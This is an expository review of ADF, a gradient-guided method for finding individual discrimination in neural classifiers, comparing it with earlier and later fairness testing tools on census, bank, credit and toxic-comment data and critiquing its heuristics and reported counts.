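# White-box fairness testing of neural classifiers by Jun Sun and colleagues

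## Individual discrimination and the tools that tested for it before 2020

Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF) tests whether a neural network classifies people differently because of an attribute that should not matter, such as age, race or gender. It uses the network's gradients to search for inputs whose classification changes when only that attribute changes. Eight researchers from Zhejiang University, the National University of Singapore, Singapore Management University and Huawei developed it. The first three authors were Peixin Zhang, Jingyi Wang and Jun Sun, in that order.

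*White-box Fairness Testing through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presented the method at the 42nd International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and won an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), by the same eight people, restates the method for tabular data and extends it to text, with experiments on online comments. This journal version appeared in print in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, volume 48, issue 9, in September 2022.

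"White-box" in the first title means that the tester can inspect the model's weights and gradients. The fairness testing tools that the team set out to outperform were all black-box, meaning that they used only the model's inputs and outputs.

### The definition

Take a classifier D and an input x, which is a list of values, one for each attribute. The tester names some attributes in advance as protected. Then x is a discriminatory instance of D if the input domain contains another input x′ such that:

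- x and x′ differ in at least one protected attribute;
- x and x′ agree on every attribute that is not protected;
- D(x) ≠ D(x′).

In Zhang and colleagues' running example, a model predicts from 13 census attributes whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. If changing the gender entry in a record from 1 to 0 changes the prediction, the record is a discriminatory instance, and a model with any such instance shows individual discrimination.

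The definition does not require anyone to know what the person really earns. Most software tests need an oracle, an independent source of the right answer. Here the two labels need only match each other, so a program can generate and score tests without human help. However, a mismatch does not show which label is wrong.

Group discrimination, by contrast, is judged by totals, so a lender is fair between two groups if it approves the same share of each. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) used an imaginary loan program and applicants of two races, green and purple, to show how equal approval rates can mislead. In a simplified version of their example, half of each group has large savings, and the program approves only green applicants with large savings and purple applicants with small savings. The approval rate is 50% for both races, so the program passes a group test,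 even though every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their race been different.

Galhotra and colleagues define a group score, the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates among groups, and a causal score, the share of inputs that are discriminatory instances. They prove that the group score never exceeds the causal score over the whole input domain. A low causal score therefore guarantees a low group score, but the reverse does not hold. With two races, green and purple, each green application can be paired with a purple one that is otherwise identical. If the program approves 65% of the purple applications and 23% of the green ones, at least 42% of the pairs must contain one approval and one refusal, so the causal score is at least as high as the group score of 42%.

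The proof requires the full domain, in which every application has a counterpart that is identical except for the protected attribute. Real customer data does not include such a counterpart for every application. If older customers have higher incomes and larger savings, a program that looks only at income and savings will approve a larger share of them, and a group test on those customers will show a gap even though no discriminatory instance exists.

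Under this definition, a model that never receives the protected attribute passes automatically, since there is no entry to change. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, warn that withholding sensitive attributes does not make a model fair, because it can often infer ethnicity from innocuous data such as where a person lives. A test that changes only the ethnicity entry will not detect this inference, so finding no individual discrimination is weaker evidence of fairness than it may sound.

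### The discrimination check

To check whether an input x is a discriminatory instance, the tester runs the model on x, then reruns it with every other combination of protected values that their domains allow. The check can stop at the first label that differs from the original, because one difference is enough to make x a discriminatory instance.

The check takes up to N runs of the model, where N is the number of combinations of protected values. Zhang and colleagues write this as Θ(N). A gender attribute with two values requires two runs. Protecting a second attribute with five values raises N to ten, and each further attribute multiplies it again. In practice testers protect few attributes, so the check needs few runs.

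The pseudocode in the journal preprint differs slightly from this account. It changes one protected attribute at a time, so it would miss an input whose label changes only when race and gender change together. This does not affect the results of the tabular experiments, because each run treats only one attribute as protected.

The hard part is deciding which inputs to check. Thirteen attributes with ten values each would give ten trillion possible inputs, and discriminatory instances may be only a small fraction of them. The earlier tools differ mainly in how they search for these instances.

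### Three ways of searching

THEMIS, a tool by Galhotra and colleagues, draws inputs uniformly at random from the domain, checks each for discrimination, and tracks the proportion p that are discriminatory instances. After r samples, the margin of error is z\*·√(p(1−p)/r), where z\* depends on the user's chosen confidence level. Sampling stops once the margin falls below the user's limit.

Random sampling is a sensible way to measure how much a model discriminates. Estimating a rate near 10% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,460 samples, regardless of the domain's size. But when discriminatory instances are rare, random sampling is too inefficient for a tester who wants thousands of them for retraining. When Udeshi and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicts income from census data, about 0.35% of the inputs were discriminatory.

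AEQUITAS, which Udeshi and colleagues built, also begins with a random search. It then uses each discriminatory instance it finds as a seed, the starting point for a second search nearby. At each step, the second search picks one unprotected attribute, raises or lowers its value by 1, checks the altered input for discrimination, and continues from that input.

Searching near a known discriminatory pair should reveal more such pairs because a reasonable model is robust, meaning its output seldom changes when its input changes slightly. For example, if a model gives different labels to a man and an otherwise identical woman, adding an hour to both their working weeks will probably leave each label unchanged. The new pair is then discriminatory too.

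AEQUITAS comes in three variants. The simplest chooses attributes and directions uniformly at random. The semi-directed variant learns which direction to move each attribute, and the fully-directed variant also learns which attributes to move. When a move produces a discriminatory instance, the fully-directed search raises the probability of that direction and that attribute by a small fixed amount (0.001 in the reported experiments). When a move fails, it lowers the probability of that direction. All seeds share one table of probabilities, so what the search learns around one seed affects how it explores later seeds, even if the seeds are dissimilar.

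Symbolic Generation (SG) takes its main idea from symbolic execution, a conventional software testing technique. Symbolic execution runs a program on some input and records the condition that held at each branch, such as x + y > 0. It then reverses one condition and passes the altered list to a constraint solver, which computes an input that satisfies it. The new input sends the program down a path that earlier tests had not reached.

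A neural network has no such branches to record. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, instead used LIME, which explains a single prediction by querying the model at many points near the input and fitting a simple model to the outputs. SG fits a small decision tree this way. It uses the conditions along the input's path through the tree in place of a program's branches, and each condition has a confidence value.

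SG then searches in two modes:

- Undirected search reverses a high-confidence condition, keeps the conditions above it in the tree and drops those below. The aim is to reach a different region of the input space.
- Directed search starts from a discriminatory instance. It reverses one low-confidence condition on an unprotected attribute and keeps all the others, so that the new input is likely to discriminate too.

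SG sorts the training data into four clusters and draws its starting points from them in rotation. A priority queue puts directed search first, fresh seeds second and undirected search last. With this ordering and a limit of 1,000 tests per run, undirected search generated no tests in ten of the twelve runs that Agarwal and colleagues report, so most of the variety came from the seeds rather than from the symbolic exploration of new paths. The preprint describes SG as suitable for deep neural networks, but its experiments use logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. A conference version, *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models*, followed in 2019.

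### What the earlier tools lacked

Zhang and colleagues compare the tools on three criteria. A search is guided if something steers it towards discriminatory instances. It is input-specific if the guidance depends on the particular input. It is lightweight if each step takes little enough computation for the search to scale.

| Tool | Guided | Input-specific | Lightweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEMIS | No | Not applicable | Yes |
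| AEQUITAS | Partly | No | Yes |
| SG | Yes | Yes | No |
| ADF | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sun and colleagues argue that THEMIS misses many combinations of values at which a model discriminates because its sampling is unguided. They also object to AEQUITAS using one table of probabilities for all inputs. In a neural network, working hours may matter a great deal to the prediction for one person and hardly at all for another, so a single table will suit few inputs well. SG avoids that problem by fitting a new tree for each input, but building the tree and running the solver both take time. SG also depends on the tree approximating the network accurately, and Sun and colleagues regard accurate, scalable explanation of neural networks as an unsolved problem.

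All three tools work even less well on text. Swapping words at random usually produces nonsense, and a language model receives each word as a long vector of numbers, which makes constraint solving impractical.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence is mixed for one part of it, Zhang and colleagues' claim that the earlier tools perform far worse on neural networks than on traditional models. In the original AEQUITAS experiments, about 2.9% of the inputs that the fully-directed search generated for the neural network were discriminatory, compared with 70% for a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with a maximum-margin boundary) whose designers had tried to make it fair. But the figure for an ordinary support vector machine was only 1.2%. Random sampling had already found few discriminatory inputs in both the neural network and the ordinary support vector machine,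 so some of the poor yield must reflect how few there were to find, and not only a weakness of the search on neural networks.

The table also doesn't compare how much access to the model each tool needs, and ADF would lose on that criterion. THEMIS, AEQUITAS and SG need only the model's inputs and outputs. ADF also needs gradients, which an outside auditor who can only query a lender's system doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the restriction but reply that people who test deep learning models can generally be assumed to have full access. That seems fair for a company testing its own product.

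### Gradients and adversarial examples

A gradient records, for each input feature, how fast and in which direction the model's output or loss changes as that feature changes. The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input in a single backward pass. Every standard deep learning library supports this. Gradients therefore allow a search to be specific to each input while using little compute.

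Zhang and colleagues took the idea from research on adversarial examples, inputs that differ only slightly from ones the model classifies correctly and that it nonetheless gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very simple recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0 according to its sign, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

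A linear model shows why this works so well. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of three features with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and no feature may change by more than 0.1. Raising the first feature, lowering the second and raising the third by 0.1 each gives the largest possible increase, 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10. Because every change raises the score, the total can be large with thousands of features even when no single change is noticeable. Random changes of the same size would raise the score about as often as they lower it, so on average they would cancel out.

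Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε set to 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%.

The AEQUITAS paper treats adversarial inputs as a nuisance, regions where robustness fails and which the search should learn to avoid. Zhang and colleagues saw that the technique for generating such inputs could guide the search for discrimination, though it had to be adapted. An adversarial attack succeeds when it pushes one input across the decision boundary, where the model's label switches. A fairness test has to put two inputs, x and x′, on opposite sides of that boundary, because their labels still agree if both cross it together.

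## How the gradient-guided search finds discriminatory instances

ADF looks for such pairs in two phases. The global phase starts from records in the training data and changes each one until it becomes a discriminatory instance or the search stops. The local phase then looks for more instances near those already found. AEQUITAS also has two phases, but ADF uses gradients in both, to change the model's output in the global phase and to keep it the same in the local phase.

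### The global phase

ADF first groups similar training records into clusters so that its seeds come from different parts of the data. It uses K-means with four clusters, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose paper *MAFT* presents a later black-box tool with the same two phases. The pseudocode in the journal preprint omits this step, although Zhang and colleagues name clustering as one of the method's main procedures.

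ADF takes seeds from the clusters in rotation. The tabular experiments used 1,000 seeds, or 600 for the smallest dataset. From each seed x, the search repeats these steps:

1. Check whether x is a discriminatory instance. If it is, save it and go to the next seed.
2. If not, list every input that differs from x only in protected attributes. Choose as x′ the one that maximizes |O_y(x′) − O_y(x)|, where O_y is the model's output for label y.
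3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x and at x′, using the same label y for both. Call these gradients g and g′.
4. For each unprotected attribute a, compare the signs of g_a and g′_a. If they match, move the attribute by one unit in the direction of that sign, which increases the loss. If they differ, leave the attribute alone.
5. Clip the result: set any value outside its attribute's allowed range to the nearest end of that range. Return to step 1.

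The search applies the same change to x and x′, so they still differ only in protected attributes. It abandons a seed after 10 rounds. Wang and colleagues observe that fewer than five rounds are usually enough if a discriminatory instance is near the seed. Each seed yields at most one discriminatory instance in this phase.

One unit is the smallest possible step because Zhang and colleagues convert every attribute to numbered categories before training. With other kinds of data, the tester must choose a step size. They warn that the global search will seldom succeed if the step is too small, and that the local search in particular may skip discriminatory instances if the step is too big.

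The preprint defines y as the true label of x. If the model already misclassifies x, raising the loss for that label makes the model more confident in its wrong answer and moves x away from the decision boundary. For those records, the method makes sense only if y is instead the label the model predicts.

### Why the search moves a pair

An ordinary adversarial attack on x alone may push both x and x′ across the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues expect this when the model's outputs for x and every possible x′ are close.

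Suppose a model predicts a high income whenever it gives that label a probability above 0.5. It gives x a probability of 0.84 and x′ a probability of 0.66, and each round of the search lowers both by 0.10. After two rounds the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.46, so the labels differ and the search has found a discriminatory instance. If x′ had started at 0.82, the probabilities would have been 0.54 and 0.52 after three rounds and 0.44 and 0.42 after four. Both labels would have changed in the same round, and the search would have missed the point at which they differed. ADF therefore picks the x′ whose output is furthest from that of x.

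Zhang and colleagues' reason for the same-sign rule in step 4 is less convincing. They want the change that makes the two outputs differ most but cannot optimize this directly, so they alternate between choosing x′ and choosing a change. They compare this to the EM algorithm, a statistical method that alternates between two kinds of estimate. They argue that where g_a and g′_a share a sign, the difference g_a − g′_a is zero, so the gap between the outputs is likely to be at a local minimum and changing the attribute could widen it.

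But two gradients with the same sign, such as 0.9 and 0.1, can be far from equal. Even where they are equal, the gap between the two losses could be at a maximum or simply flat. For a small change d in attribute a, this gap changes by about d · (g_a − g′_a). A change of one unit alters it by about 0.7 if the gradients are 0.4 and −0.3, but by only about 0.1 if they are 0.4 and 0.3. The same-sign rule therefore excludes the attributes that could separate the two records fastest.

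The preprint's toy example shows the problem. It is a small network without activation functions, so its output is a weighted sum of three inputs, the last of which is protected. The first input reaches the output by two routes, so its gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45. The search raises that input by one, turning [0, 1, 0] into [1, 1, 0]. Because the gradient is the same everywhere in such a network, the output for the counterpart [0, 1, 1] also rises by 0.45, and the gap between the two does not change. No change to an unprotected attribute could widen it. The search can still succeed, because both records move towards the decision boundary and may end up on opposite sides of it.

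Wang and colleagues describe the same rule as lowering the model's confidence in the original label for both records until one of them crosses the decision boundary. On this reading, the rule is an adversarial attack on two records at once. The heuristic is reasonable, but both records can still cross together. ADF reduces that risk by starting with the widest available gap, taking small steps and checking after each one.

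The search also needs nonzero gradients. If a model is so confident that its gradients round to zero, the search changes no attributes and repeats the same check in every remaining round. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes vanishing gradients as a weakness of ADF that a later tool, NeuronFair, addresses by targeting biased neurons.

### The local phase

The local phase makes up to 1,000 attempts around each instance that the global phase found. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes about 10 global and 1,000 local iterations as typical of tools in this family.

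The search now has a pair with different labels, and it needs to change the unprotected attributes without pushing either record across the boundary. Like the local search in AEQUITAS, it relies on the model being robust to small changes. ADF therefore favours attributes with small gradients at both records. It selects an unprotected attribute a with probability

p_a = [1 / (|g_a| + |g′_a|)] / Σ_b [1 / (|g_b| + |g′_b|)]

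where the sum runs over all unprotected attributes b. Protected attributes have probability zero. If the two absolute gradients add up to 0.1 for one attribute and 0.4 for another, the search picks the first attribute four times as often.

ADF then raises or lowers the chosen attribute by one unit, with equal probability, clips the result and checks it for discrimination. The direction can be random because changing an attribute with a small gradient should have little effect either way. ADF calculates the probability of choosing each attribute from the gradients at the current pair, so, unlike in AEQUITAS, other seeds do not affect it.

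The preprint does not explain what happens when a step fails. Its pseudocode continues from the altered record, but the next step requires an x′ with a different label, and no such x′ exists for a record that has just failed the check. Wang and colleagues' version avoids this problem by resetting the record after a failure.

### A worked example from census data

Zhang and colleagues follow one record from the Census Income dataset through both phases. The only protected attribute is gender, the ninth of the record's 13 values, coded as 1 for male and 0 for female. The last two values are hours worked per week and native country.

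| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Seed x | 4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 40, 100 |
| Counterpart x′ | 4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **0**, 0, 0, 40, 100 |
| Direction of the global step | 0, +1, 0, 0, −1, +1, −1, 0, **+1**, 0, 0, +1, −1 |
| Global find, after clipping | 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 41, 39 |
| Local find | 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 40, 39 |

The model gives x and x′ the same label, so the seed is not a discriminatory instance. One global step turns the seed into a new record that is a discriminatory instance, because changing its gender from 1 to 0 changes the prediction.

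Clipping cancels two entries in the direction. One is the −1 for the fifth attribute, which is already at its minimum of 0. The other is the +1 for gender, which looks like a mistake because the pseudocode never changes a protected attribute. Four other attributes, including working hours, change by one unit each.

Native country changes by much more. The dataset numbers its 40 countries from 0 to 39 and uses 100 for a missing country. The step lowers 100 to 99, and clipping then lowers 99 to 39, the highest valid code. The supposed unit step has changed the value by 61 and assigned a particular country to a person of unknown origin. The gradient at 100 describes the effect of a small change there, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a change this large.

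The clipping procedure runs over every attribute, so it changes native country from 100 to 39 the first time it processes a record with a missing country, even if the gradient did not select that attribute. The new record still meets the definition of a discriminatory instance, because the male and female versions both have country 39. But we can't tell from the example whether the four guided steps or the accidental change of country exposed the discrimination.

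Ordinary unit steps are also questionable for this attribute, because country codes have no meaningful order and adding one just selects the next country in the list. Clipping also treats each attribute separately, so it cannot reject a combination of values that are individually valid but impossible together. *Latent Imitator* (2023) objects more broadly that such methods do not guarantee natural or legitimate inputs.

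For the local step, ADF calculates a selection probability of 0.612 for working hours and 0.131 for native country. The fifth attribute has a probability of 0.002, so its combined gradient is about 300 times that of working hours. The search picks working hours and lowers the value from 41 to 40, which reverses the global phase's change to that attribute. The result is another discriminatory instance that differs from the global one by a single working hour a week, an attribute the model hardly uses for this person.

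### Searching text

The journal version applies the same two phases to classifiers that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The classifiers are recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time. Each protected attribute now corresponds to a list of words. If ethnicity is protected and a comment contains "African", its counterparts are copies of the comment with another ethnic term in place of that word. Zhang and colleagues drew up lists by hand for religion, country, ethnicity and race, with 160 values for country. A comment can serve as a seed only if it contains a listed word.

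The text classifiers represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that places words from similar contexts close together. The team used 50-number embeddings from GloVe, a public set, so the gradient for each word also has 50 entries. ADF cannot add one unit to a word, and moving the word's embedding along its gradient would usually lead to a point that matches no word, so ADF replaces the word with one of the 10 most similar words.

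The global step has two versions, each modelled on an existing attack on text classifiers. The version that follows Adversarial Sequence Craft (ASC) first picks the unprotected word with the greatest impact, measured as the largest entry of |g_a − g′_a|. Among the 10 similar words, it then selects the replacement c that minimizes ‖sign(x_a − c) − sign(g_a)‖, where x_a is the embedding of the original word. This is meant to push the comment towards the decision boundary, but it does so only if g is the gradient of the model's score for the original label. With the gradient of the loss, which the tabular version needs, the formula would favour words that push the comment away from the boundary.

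The version that follows HotFlip tries all 10 replacements for every unprotected word and picks the one with the largest value of

|g_a · (x_a − c) − g′_a · (x_a − c)|

This estimates how much a replacement would change the gap between the two comments. The absolute value removes the sign, so the chosen word may narrow the gap instead of widening it. Because it tries every word, the HotFlip version takes 3.95 seconds per iteration, compared with 0.83 for the ASC version, but it found more than twice as many instances in the global phase across all the text experiments.

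Both text versions look for words where g and g′ differ, while the tabular version looks for attributes where they have the same sign. The text versions are therefore closer to the stated aim of making the two outputs diverge.

In the text experiments, Zhang and colleagues also compared using a pair with attacking x alone on 16 combinations of dataset, model and protected attribute. The pair found more instances every time, with an average gain of 22% for the ASC version and 18% for HotFlip. This supports using a pair, but it also suggests that joint crossing is a limited problem, since attacking one comment alone still produced most of the pair's total. The preprint reports no such comparison for tabular data, where the same-sign rule applies.

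The local phase works much as it does for tables. The search is more likely to choose words with small gradients, measured by each gradient's largest absolute entry, and it replaces the chosen word with a randomly picked one of its 10 similar words.

### Which words may change

The preprint's text example starts from a Wikipedia discussion comment that contains the word "African", with ethnicity as the protected attribute. Of the versions that substitute another ethnicity, the one with "Latino" differs most in output from the original, but both receive the same label. ADF then selects an unprotected word to change, "Jews". The 10 candidate replacements are "Jewish", "Christians", "Nazis", "Catholics", "Muslims", "Arabs", "Jew", "Germans", "Gypsies" and "Orthodox". ADF chooses "Gypsies", which makes the comment a discriminatory instance. In the local phase, replacing "many" with "several"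 produces another.

The local change preserves the meaning well enough, but the global change does not. Embeddings bring together words that appear in similar contexts, so the candidates that Zhang and colleagues call synonyms can differ greatly in meaning. For example, the list for "Jews" includes "Nazis". The new comment is about different people, and its actual toxicity may also have changed, because many Roma regard "Gypsies" as a slur. The comparison between "African" and "Latino" is still fair because both versions contain the new word, but the result is weak evidence about how the model treats the original comment.

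Similarity measures may not catch such a change. For one model, Zhang and colleagues found that generated comments differed from the originals by an average of 3.13 words, in a dataset where comments average 81 words. By that measure, replacing "Jews" with "Gypsies" counts as one changed word, the same as replacing "many" with "several".

The example also shows how much the search depends on the protected word lists. "Jews" names an ethnic and religious group, but ADF treated it as an ordinary word. The word may have been missing from the ethnicity list or included only on the religion list, which this run did not protect. If the model reacts differently to "Jews" and "Gypsies", that may itself be bias, but here the search uses the reaction only to reach a difference between "African" and "Latino".

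Zhang and colleagues describe compiling the lists as a manageable, one-time task, but later acknowledge that a complete list is nearly impossible. "Black" and "white" can refer to race or colour, and ADF cannot distinguish these meanings without manual labelling. Gender can appear in "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress" as well as in "male" and "female". If a list omits "actress", the search will never compare a comment about an actress with the same comment about an actor, and it may replace the word as though it were unrelated to gender.

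## How many instances the search finds, and what the count is worth

Zhang and colleagues tested ADF on three tabular datasets that are common in fairness research. They trained a six-layer fully connected network on each. The census data have 32,561 training records, and the protected attribute was age, race or gender in turn. The bank data cover more than 45,000 customers of a Portuguese bank. The model predicts who will sign up for a term deposit, and age is protected. The credit data have only 600 records. The model rates each person's credit, and age or gender is protected.

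### The tabular results

The team gave AEQUITAS and ADF the same number of global seeds and the same number of local attempts around each discriminatory instance the global search found. The table shows how many discriminatory instances remained after the team removed duplicates.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | AEQUITAS | ADF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 42.5 |
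| Census | Race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 29.4 |
| Census | Gender | 2,930 | 47,644 | 16.3 |
| Bank | Age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 40.8 |
| Credit | Age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 6.1 |
| Credit | Gender | 4,996 | 73,497 | 14.7 |

The team's headline figure is that ADF finds about 25 times as many instances as AEQUITAS. This is the mean of the six ratios. The pooled totals are 1,115,722 for ADF and 66,136 for AEQUITAS, a ratio of about 17. The average success rate was 40.9% for ADF and 18.2% for AEQUITAS.

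The success rates account for only a little over a factor of two in the gap. The rest arises because ADF tried 9.6 times as many distinct inputs on average. This is mainly due to the design of the experiment, which allowed 1,000 local attempts for each global find. AEQUITAS draws its global inputs at random and made far fewer global finds. With age protected in the census data, it made 101 and ADF made 658, which gave them about 101,000 and 658,000 local attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the many duplicates AEQUITAS generated, but duplicates explain only a small part of it, since about 56% of AEQUITAS's attempts produced a distinct input, compared with 75% of ADF's.

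ADF has a better global search, but the final count multiplies that advantage by up to 1,000, because each instance the global search finds becomes a seed for 1,000 local attempts. To compare the local searches alone, the team gave all three tools the same seeds. ADF found an average of 540 new instances per seed, SG 420 and AEQUITAS 228. AEQUITAS also found fewer per seed as it went on, while ADF's yield stayed steady. This supports the argument for guiding the search according to each input.

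SG does not divide neatly into the same two phases, so Zhang and colleagues ran SG and ADF for 500 seconds each. ADF found 6.5 times as many instances on average. The success rates were almost equal, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for SG, so ADF's advantage came from speed. That result depends on how well they implemented SG, because its code was not public and they wrote their own version from the published description.

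Sun and colleagues did not run THEMIS, because earlier work had found it much less effective. AEQUITAS's global phase gives some idea of how random sampling would have done.

ADF took an average of 80 seconds to find 1,000 instances, with a range of 59 to 107. AEQUITAS averaged 164 seconds and SG averaged 779. SG's slowest run, on the census data with gender as the protected attribute, took 2,128 seconds.

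### The text results

On text, ADF found 2.68 times as many instances on average as a baseline search that replaced randomly chosen words with random similar ones. ADF took about 1,200 seconds to find 5,000 instances, and the baseline took about 1,100.

Here too, most of the difference comes from the number of starting points. In the local phase, 91.7% of ADF's distinct texts were discriminatory, compared with 82.7% of those from random substitution. Almost any small edit to a discriminatory comment gives another. For one of the networks trained on Wikipedia comments, with country protected, 31 of the 1,000 seed comments were discriminatory before any change. Random substitution added 29 more in the global phase and ADF added 131. From these starting points, the local phase produced 47,094 instances with random substitution and 145,481 with ADF.

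### Reruns by other teams

Teams that built newer tools have rerun ADF as a baseline. The table compares the original counts with those from *NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and from Quan and colleagues.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Original | NeuronFair team | Quan's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Age | 256,980 | 188,057 | 229,544 |
| Census | Race | 139,179 | 57,716 | 45,150 |
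| Census | Gender | 47,644 | 33,365 | 50,331 |
| Bank | Age | 364,758 | 167,361 | 236,844 |
| Credit | Age | 233,664 | 236,551 | 197,949 |
| Credit | Gender | 73,497 | 57,386 | 30,052 |

Most of the reruns found fewer instances than the original paper, and both reruns for race in the census data found less than half the original number. Each team trained its own networks, and an input that is discriminatory for one network may not be for another. Counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same tool and dataset, and the lower counts do not mean that the original ones were wrong.

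The reruns were also slower. With race as the protected attribute in the census data, the original team needed 66 seconds per 1,000 instances, and Zheng and colleagues needed 268. In *Latent Imitator*, ADF found 11,827 instances in an hour, or about 304 seconds per 1,000. Both reruns used graphics cards similar to or newer than the original team's.

### What the successors changed

In *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) introduced EIDIG, which keeps ADF's two phases. Its global search adds momentum, so each step also uses gradients from earlier rounds. Its local search reuses one set of attribute probabilities for several steps instead of computing new gradients each time. They reported that EIDIG found 19% more instances than ADF and was 121% faster.

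NeuronFair looks for the neurons whose activation changes most when the protected attribute changes, then computes gradients from those neurons instead of from the network's output. The shorter path through the network lowers the risk that the gradient vanishes. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, NeuronFair found 1.7 times as many instances as ADF in total, in about half the time per instance. It found slightly fewer than ADF on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending.

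MAFT, the tool by Wang and colleagues, does without access to the gradient. It raises each attribute by a small amount h and estimates the gradient from the change in the model's output:

g_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)] / h

Here f is the model's output probability and e_i is a list with 1 for attribute i and 0 for every other attribute. The model can process all the altered records in one batch, so the estimate takes little time. Wang and colleagues recommend h = 1. MAFT found 7.9% more instances than ADF and was 71% faster. An outside auditor can use MAFT if the system returns probabilities and not only labels, which removes much of the practical objection to ADF's need for gradients.

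The improvements in speed are better supported than the improvements in count. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of instances that ADF, EIDIG and MAFT generate. Quan and colleagues ran ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair on 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, and the methods generated an average of 140,958, 145,420 and 138,038 instances, respectively. EIDIG took 11,457 seconds on average, compared with 40,573 for ADF and 33,528 for NeuronFair.

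### A genetic search without gradients

Quan and colleagues dropped the gradient altogether. They first asked how a search should divide a fixed budget between its global and local phases. They spread a total of 100,000 local attempts over 100, 200, 400 or 500 instances found in the global phase.

| Global finds × local attempts for each | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
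| 200 × 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

Every tool found more instances when it started from more global finds and spent less time around each. Going from 100 to 500 global finds raised the totals by 56% to 61%. ADF also found more instances than both of its successors at every setting. This suggests that ADF's local search is at least as good as theirs, and that any lead they have in other experiments comes from the global phase. The comparison leaves out the time needed to make the global finds, which Quan and colleagues consider small.

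Their own tool, GRFT, therefore focuses on the global phase, where it uses a genetic algorithm. From each seed it creates 100 variants by randomly changing unprotected attributes. It scores each variant by how much the model's output probabilities change when the protected attributes change. It then forms the next generation by swapping attribute values between high-scoring variants and making further random changes. The search stops at the first generation that contains a discriminatory instance and keeps every such instance in that generation, so a single seed can yield many discriminatory instances, unlike in ADF.

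The local phase is a plain random search. It raises or lowers one unprotected attribute by 1, keeps the change if the new record is discriminatory, and undoes it otherwise.

GRFT found an average of 358,843 instances in 68 seconds, compared with ADF's 140,958 in about 40,600 seconds. Quan and colleagues write that GRFT beat every other tool on every dataset and attribute combination, but their results include two exceptions. ADF found 236,844 instances in the bank data, compared with GRFT's 138,389. ADF was also slightly ahead on the census data when age and race were both protected.

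Gradient-guided search found more instances per attempt, but each attempt took far longer. On the original networks, GRFT found about ten times as many instances as ADF in the global search, and so could make about ten times as many local attempts, but it ended with only 2.5 times as many instances. When Quan and colleagues replaced GRFT's random local search with EIDIG's gradient-guided one and kept the number of attempts the same, the total rose from 13,079 to 23,039, but the time rose from 1.8 seconds to 706.

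Part of that slowness may come from the software. GRFT processes all its seeds in batches, which Quan and colleagues consider difficult for the gradient-based tools. But standard deep learning libraries can compute gradients in batches, so a faster version of ADF seems possible. The number of instances found per attempt would matter more to an auditor who pays for each query to a model than to a developer who can run millions of queries at almost no cost.

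### What the count measures

A large count shows that a model discriminates on many inputs, but not how often it discriminates, because the search targets inputs where discrimination is likely. With gender protected in the census data, 37 of AEQUITAS's 1,000 random global inputs (3.7%) were discriminatory, while ADF's success rate for the same network and attribute was 18%. The 3.7% rate is the better estimate of how common discriminatory instances are across the input domain, but it is still a weak guide to the rate among real applicants, who are not spread evenly over the domain.

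The count also does not give the number of separate faults. Two instances that differ by one working hour a week may reflect the same underlying behaviour, yet each adds one to the total. Zhang and colleagues propose clustering instances into equivalence classes as future work.

The count is also far from complete. Quan and colleagues compared the instances that four tools found in the census data. GRFT found 72,729 that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all missed, and only 259 that at least one of them also found. With so little overlap, each tool must be finding only a small part of a very large set.

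The original team reports 100% accuracy for its credit network, which raises a further doubt about the credit results. Zheng and colleagues also report 100%, but Quan and colleagues reached only 76.2% and Wang and colleagues 78.25% on credit data from the same source. A perfect score on such a hard task suggests that the network memorized its 600 records, and *Latent Imitator* describes the credit model as overfitted. The network may behave erratically between those records, so instances found there may reveal little about a model that a bank would use. Overfitting does not explain the whole result, because Quan and colleagues still found 197,949 instances with ADF on their less accurate network when age was the protected attribute, though the count for gender fell from 73,497 to 30,052.

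### Whether the inputs are realistic

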